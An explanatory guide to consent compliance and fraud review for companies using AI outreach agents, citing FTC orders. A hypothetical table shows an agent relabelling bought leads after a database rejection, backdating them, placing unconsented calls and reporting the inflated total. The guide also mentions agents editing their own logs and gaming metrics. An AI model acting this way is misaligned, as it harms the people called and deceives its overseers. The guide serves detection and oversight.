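Ridgeline should check the suppression list immediately before every call, including retries. If it removes people who have opted out only when it builds the day's call list at 8 a.m., a woman who opts out at 10 a.m. could still get a call at 2 p.m. The law may allow a company several days to act on some opt-outs, but software can do it at once. However, checking before each call makes the dialler depend on another system. If Ridgeline normally makes 500 calls an hour, an hour's failure of that system would force it to postpone 500 calls. Letting calls through during a failure would avoid the delay, but some would go to people who had opted out.

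The suppression list held Boyd's office number and the dialler had her mobile, so perfect timing wouldn't have helped her. Ridgeline needs to record a refusal against the person as well as the number, so that the refusal also covers any number an agent finds later. The Enterprise Communications Advocacy Coalition had asked the FTC to base company do-not-call lists on numbers rather than people. According to the Federal Register notice, companies must record both, along with the seller, the telemarketer that called, the date and the product on offer. However, if Ridgeline matches by name, it may also stop calling a different Teresa Boyd who wants to hear from it.

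### What a digital signature proves

Ridgeline could ask its suppliers to sign their records digitally. The supplier's software computes a short code from the record and uses a secret key to turn that code into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character in the record makes the check fail. A digital signature is different from the electronic signature in US consent law, which can be a click on a form.

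If Nailbook had signed Boyd's record, nobody could have changed "January" to "April" without making the signature check fail. Nailbook would also find it hard to deny that the record was its own, which could help Ridgeline in a dispute. But the signature would cover whatever Nailbook put in the record, true or not. A consent farm can sign a record of a visit that never happened, and the check will succeed. If MindSift had signed its false statement that everyone had "explicitly opted in", the signature would have shown only that the statement came from MindSift and that nobody had altered it.

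Wang and colleagues also treat protecting a record from alteration as separate from how the record was created. Few of the agent systems they surveyed reported any such protection, so signatures would still be an improvement. But Ridgeline has to keep its signing key away from its agents, because an agent that can both write and sign a consent record could give a guess the same valid signature as a real form.

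## Reviewing an agent's work for signs of lead fraud

A consent record can have a valid signature and still be false, so a reviewer also has to check how the agent came to write it. The agent's trajectory shows how, but a reviewer who judges each action separately can read the whole trajectory and miss the fraud.

Suppose Harlow Roofing sets its outreach agent a target of 1,000 website leads in November, each with consent to an AI voice call. The website normally gets about 4,000 visits a month and produces 200 such leads. With a week to go, the agent has its usual 200 and does the following:

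| Date | What the agent does | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| November 23 | Buys 800 aged leads from a broker for $320 | Sales teams often buy lists. |
| November 24 | Tries to add them to the call list, but the database rejects them because nobody agreed to calls from Harlow | The database is doing its job. |
| November 24 | Changes their source from "broker" to "Harlow web form" | Staff correct wrong labels every week. |
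| November 24 | Changes the date of every request to November 24 | Imported files often have faulty dates. |
| November 25 | Starts an AI call campaign to "new web enquiries" | Harlow bought the agent to make calls. |
| November 25 | Reports 1,000 web leads | That was the target. |

The accounts department sees a small purchase, the database manager sees some edits, and the sales manager sees a campaign. Only someone who follows the 800 leads through every step can see that Harlow is phoning people who never used its form. One call to each could cost Harlow $400,000 under the TCPA.

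If one agent buys the leads, another cleans the data and a third makes the calls, no single agent's log covers the whole fraud. The reviewer then has to join the logs, preferably by phone number rather than lead ID.

### Signs of fraud and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| More web leads than the traffic could yield | Some people signed up at a home show, or their browsers blocked the script that counts visits. | Count form submissions in the web server's own log. |
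| Consent dated after the first contact | The first contact was an email, which needed no consent, or two systems use different time zones. | Get the time of the first AI call from the phone company. |
| Many leads with the same attribute | The form has a default value, or people in one office share an internet address. | Submit a test form and see what it records. |
| A source changed after a rejection | The original label was wrong. | Look for new evidence that arrived between the rejection and the change. |
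| A new form with a weaker disclosure | A designer adapted the page for phones and the text shrank. | Compare the saved pages and the reasons given for the change. |
| A report that doesn't match the tool results | The agent reused an earlier check, or the log lost some entries. | Find the earlier result or run the check again. |

A reviewer can easily compare leads with traffic. Harlow's 1,000 leads from 4,000 visits would mean a quarter of visitors agreed to AI calls, up from the usual 5%. A good advertisement might explain some of the increase, but it would probably bring more visitors too. A reviewer could have found reason to question Response Tree's leads in the same way. If one visitor in ten completed a form, its sites would have needed 100,000 visitors a day to produce the 10,000 daily leads the FTC described.

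A lead's date can be impossible. In the Response Tree case, TCPAWorld reported leads that were older than the websites they supposedly came from, which a time-zone error is unlikely to explain.

Most signs are weak on their own, and a reviewer who investigates every edited date will soon start ignoring the alerts. Looking for several signs on the same leads is more useful. Harlow's 800 leads are more than the traffic could have produced, share one request date, had their source changed after a rejection, and appear in a report that contradicts the purchase record. A search for leads with an edited source, an edited date and a call within two days would have found them.

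### Evidence the agent did not produce

To settle whether the leads are genuine, Harlow needs evidence from places where the agent can't write.

**Web-server logs** should show about 1,000 submissions at matching times if 1,000 people submitted the form. The logs are less helpful if the agent used a web browser to fill in the form itself, because the server would have recorded those submissions too. But those submissions might still all come from the agent's own internet address or arrive at suspiciously regular intervals.

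**Vendor invoices.** The broker's invoice shows that Harlow bought 800 leads the day before 800 new "web leads" appeared. The reviewer should get the invoice from the accounts department or the broker, not from the agent. An invoice won't show which contacts the agent made up or copied from a directory for free, or where the broker got its leads.

A month with few or no complaints is poor evidence that an agent's calls had consent. Citizens Disability made 25.7 million calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry, and an FTC database held more than 10,000 complaints about them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025). That is about one complaint for every 2,500 calls. At that rate, an agent could make 5,000 calls without consent and cause only two complaints. The rate is only a rough guide, because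 people also complained directly to the company and some received dozens of calls.

Citizens Disability said that after specific complaints, it had reviewed the evidence of consent with its lead generators, the businesses that had sold it the leads. Harlow would make a similar mistake if it had the agent investigate complaints about the agent's own work. Complaints should also go to a mailbox the agent doesn't manage, because otherwise the agent could file "I never asked for this" under "not interested".

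Harlow can't use an AI voice call to ask people whether they agreed to AI voice calls, because that call might require the consent in doubt. An employee could instead email them or dial by hand, without a sales pitch, and skip anyone who has asked not to be contacted. The contact details should come from another source where possible.

"Have you asked a roofing company for an estimate this month?" is a better opening than "You filled in our form on the 24th, didn't you?", because some people will say yes to the second question without remembering the form. People also forget forms they did fill in, so no one should call a lead false after a "no" without first searching the server log. A "yes" confirms only that the person asked for an estimate, so the employee should also ask whether they agreed to automated calls.

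### How many leads to check

Contacting everyone on a list of 10,000 would take too long, but a reviewer can contact a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share of false leads. If a share *p* of the leads is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen leads are all genuine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the leads are false, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains no false leads is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. The chance is even lower if the false share is higher. A reviewer who checks 59 leads and finds that all are genuine can therefore say with 95% confidence that the false share is below about 5%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular list has a false share below that level, which also depends on what the reviewer knew about the list beforehand.

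Getting the limit down to 1% takes a clean sample of 299 leads. Dividing three by the number of leads checked gives a quick estimate of the limit when the sample is clean. The table shows what could remain undetected in a list of 10,000.

| Leads checked, all genuine | Limit on the false share | False leads that could remain | Damages for one unlawful call to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 1,000 | $500,000 |
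| 59 | 5% | 500 | $250,000 |
| 149 | 2% | 200 | $100,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 | $50,000 |

If one of the 59 is false, the limit rises to about 7.8%. A reviewer who wants to allow for one false lead and still stay below 5% must plan from the start to check 93. The calculation is invalid if the reviewer adds leads after a bad result and stops as soon as the numbers look better.

A sample of the whole list is also weak evidence about each supplier. If only ten of the sampled leads came from one broker, and all ten were genuine, up to about 26% of that broker's leads could still be false. Checking 59 leads per supplier solves this but can take much more work. Citizens Disability had used more than 50 lead generators since 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, so it would have had to check about 3,000 leads.

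A random sample usually misses small frauds. If an agent invented 20 leads out of 10,000, a random sample of 59 leads would miss all of them about 89% of the time. The reviewer should therefore also investigate leads with suspicious histories, but keep those results out of the random sample.

### How a clean sample can mislead

The calculation works only if every lead has the same chance of selection. Of Harlow's 1,000 leads, the 200 genuine ones came first, so a reviewer who checks the first 59 will find no problem, although 80% of the list is false. The same thing could happen if the agent chose the sample. Harlow should save a copy of the list, draw the sample with a random number generator outside the agent's control, and not let the agent see which leads were selected, because it could alter those 59 records before the review.

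Missing replies can bias even a properly drawn sample, because an invented person is much less likely to reply than a real one. Suppose an employee contacts 100 randomly chosen leads, of whom 59 confirm their requests and 41 never answer. Counting only the replies would put the false share at zero, but if all 41 silent leads were false, it would be 41%. The employee should report those 41 as unresolved and look for other evidence, such as a matching submission in the server log.

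Forged proof does more damage, because a reviewer who only reads consent files will pass every false lead if the forged files look just like the real ones. In that case, six thousand clean results would be no better evidence of real consent than sixty.

A check that catches only some forgeries is still useful. If it detects a share *d* of false leads, the chance of a clean sample becomes (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If the check catches one false lead in four, 59 clean results support an upper limit of only about 20% on the false share. Bringing that limit back to 5% would take 239 clean results. It may take less work to improve the check, for example by asking people directly.

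### What the Fluent and Citizens Disability orders require

Two court orders show what continuous monitoring can involve. In August 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida approved the order against Fluent in its *Order Granting Renewed Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023). The FTC lists Citizens Disability as under order too. Both companies agreed to the terms without admitting or denying the allegations.

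The terms appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Renewed Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) for Fluent, and in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) for Citizens Disability. Fluent's duties cover the publishers that send it visitors, and Citizens Disability's cover the lead generators that sell it leads. Both companies must:

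- get a copy of each materially distinct advertisement or web page before the public sees it, and approve or reject it in writing;
- find out where and when it appeared;
- investigate complaints promptly and write a report on what they find;
- suspend a supplier and refuse to pay it if they know, or should know, that it misled people;
- drop a supplier for good if it breaks the rules again after two suspensions (within five years, in Citizens Disability's case);
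- make a named employee responsible for the system.

Fluent must also review its own advertisements, including the pages they link to, before publishing them. When it works with a network of publishers, it must require the network to review its members' material.

Under the approval rule, an outreach agent could draft a new form, but a person would have to approve it. Neither order defines "materially distinct", so hundreds of small changes might each escape approval. For example, an agent could make the consent text slightly paler each time until nobody can read it. The reviewer should compare each new page with the last one a person approved, not with the agent's previous version.

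Fluent must also keep heat maps, recordings of visits and records of its A/B tests, which compare versions of a page, for five years. An agent's losing versions are worth keeping too, because if the clear disclosure lost to the faint one 30 times, the test results show what the agent was optimising. For advertisements that an outside platform such as Meta generates automatically, the Citizens Disability order lets the company keep the components it supplied, the performance data and the monitoring reports instead of every version. A company whose own agent writes the pages has less reason to rely on that exception.

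A reviewer can leave disputed leads out of an agent's score until someone has checked them. This is the closest equivalent to refusing to pay for the leads, since an agent doesn't get paid.

Both orders let the government pose as a consumer or supplier without warning. Harlow can test its agent in a similar way by submitting its own form with the consent box empty and a phone number it uses nowhere else. If the agent's AI voice calls that number, something between the form and the dialler has treated the empty box as consent.

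Venable's *FTC Settlements with Lead Generators Offer Roadmap for Consumer Consent* says the Fluent order essentially makes the company "its own monitor". Self-monitoring is a weakness as well as a burden, since Citizens Disability had already claimed to audit the websites behind its leads. The orders go further by requiring written decisions and cutting off payment, but they mostly require companies to review advertisements and forms. Those reviews wouldn't expose leads with falsified origins, like those Rothermel and Prapaisilp describe in the Response Tree case. Neither order requires the company to ask a random sample of people whether they made the request, so a company that copies these duties should add that check.

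Other companies have no general duty to follow these terms, which Venable notes aren't directly found in the FTC Act or the Telemarketing Sales Rule, but some will find them in their contracts. Fluent's *General Publisher Terms and Conditions* include the order as an exhibit and define approved material as material that Fluent or a publisher network has reviewed before display. In October 2026 warning letters to the healthcare industry, FTC staff also asked for a comprehensive review of advertisements, websites, affiliates and sales agents. The staff set no deadline and didn't ask for a written reply, according to National Law Review.

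### What to do after finding false leads

Harlow should pause the whole campaign, including scheduled retries and follow-up texts, and take away the agent's permission to edit records. The 200 genuine leads will have to wait too, but Harlow can release them once it has matched them to the server log.

An employee should copy the trajectory, the edit history, the broker's original file, the call records and the agent's instructions before anyone corrects the database. The agent shouldn't do this itself, because an agent in AISI's security test edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it.

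Harlow should block the 800 false leads from use and store them separately, because deleting them destroys evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's order gave Citizens Disability 30 days to destroy most of its old consumer data, but made an exception for evidence in pending or expected lawsuits. Harlow also needs to keep the phone numbers of people who told it to stop contacting them.

To trace the people affected, the reviewer should search for every lead whose source changed after a rejection, including in earlier months, because November may not have been the first time. For each person, Harlow needs to know which calls it made, which texts it sent, and where copies of the data went, possibly to another agent's memory or a call centre's system. If someone asks where Harlow got their number, Harlow should name the broker, even if the edited record lists a different source.

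**Notifying buyers.** If Harlow had also sold 300 of the false leads to a solar company, that company should be told. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation as to Entry of Order for Permanent Injunction* (2024) gave Response Tree 60 days to identify everyone who had received its data and 90 days to notify them. Buyers that had already used the data for telemarketing could keep it only to comply with recordkeeping rules. Fluent had 90 days for both tasks. Fluent also can't sell those buyers data again until they confirm in writing that they followed the instructions to destroy what they had, subject to limited exceptions.

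Ninety days is far too long when the buyer has an AI dialler that could call all 300 people in an afternoon. Harlow should send the solar company the list of numbers on the day it finds the problem and ask who else has received them, because the company may have resold them. Fluent asked its buyers to delete consumer data generated before May 26, 2023, but National Law Review's *Delete It* pointed out that buyers resell such data. The orders required notices only to companies that had received data directly from Fluent or Response Tree.

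Harlow asked its agent for five times as many leads as its website normally produced, then counted them in a database the agent could edit. Replacing the model but keeping that target would encourage the same fraud. Harlow could count only leads that match the server log and have passed an employee's check. It could also accept a report of 200 leads when the agent has found only 200. If the sales manager's bonus depends on the same total, the bonus has to change as well.

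The agent may find a way around the new measure, as some agents did in *CoffeeBench*. Once submissions in the server log count towards the target, for example, the agent could fill in the form itself. Harlow should check for that in December, and ask a new random sample of people whether they made the requests.
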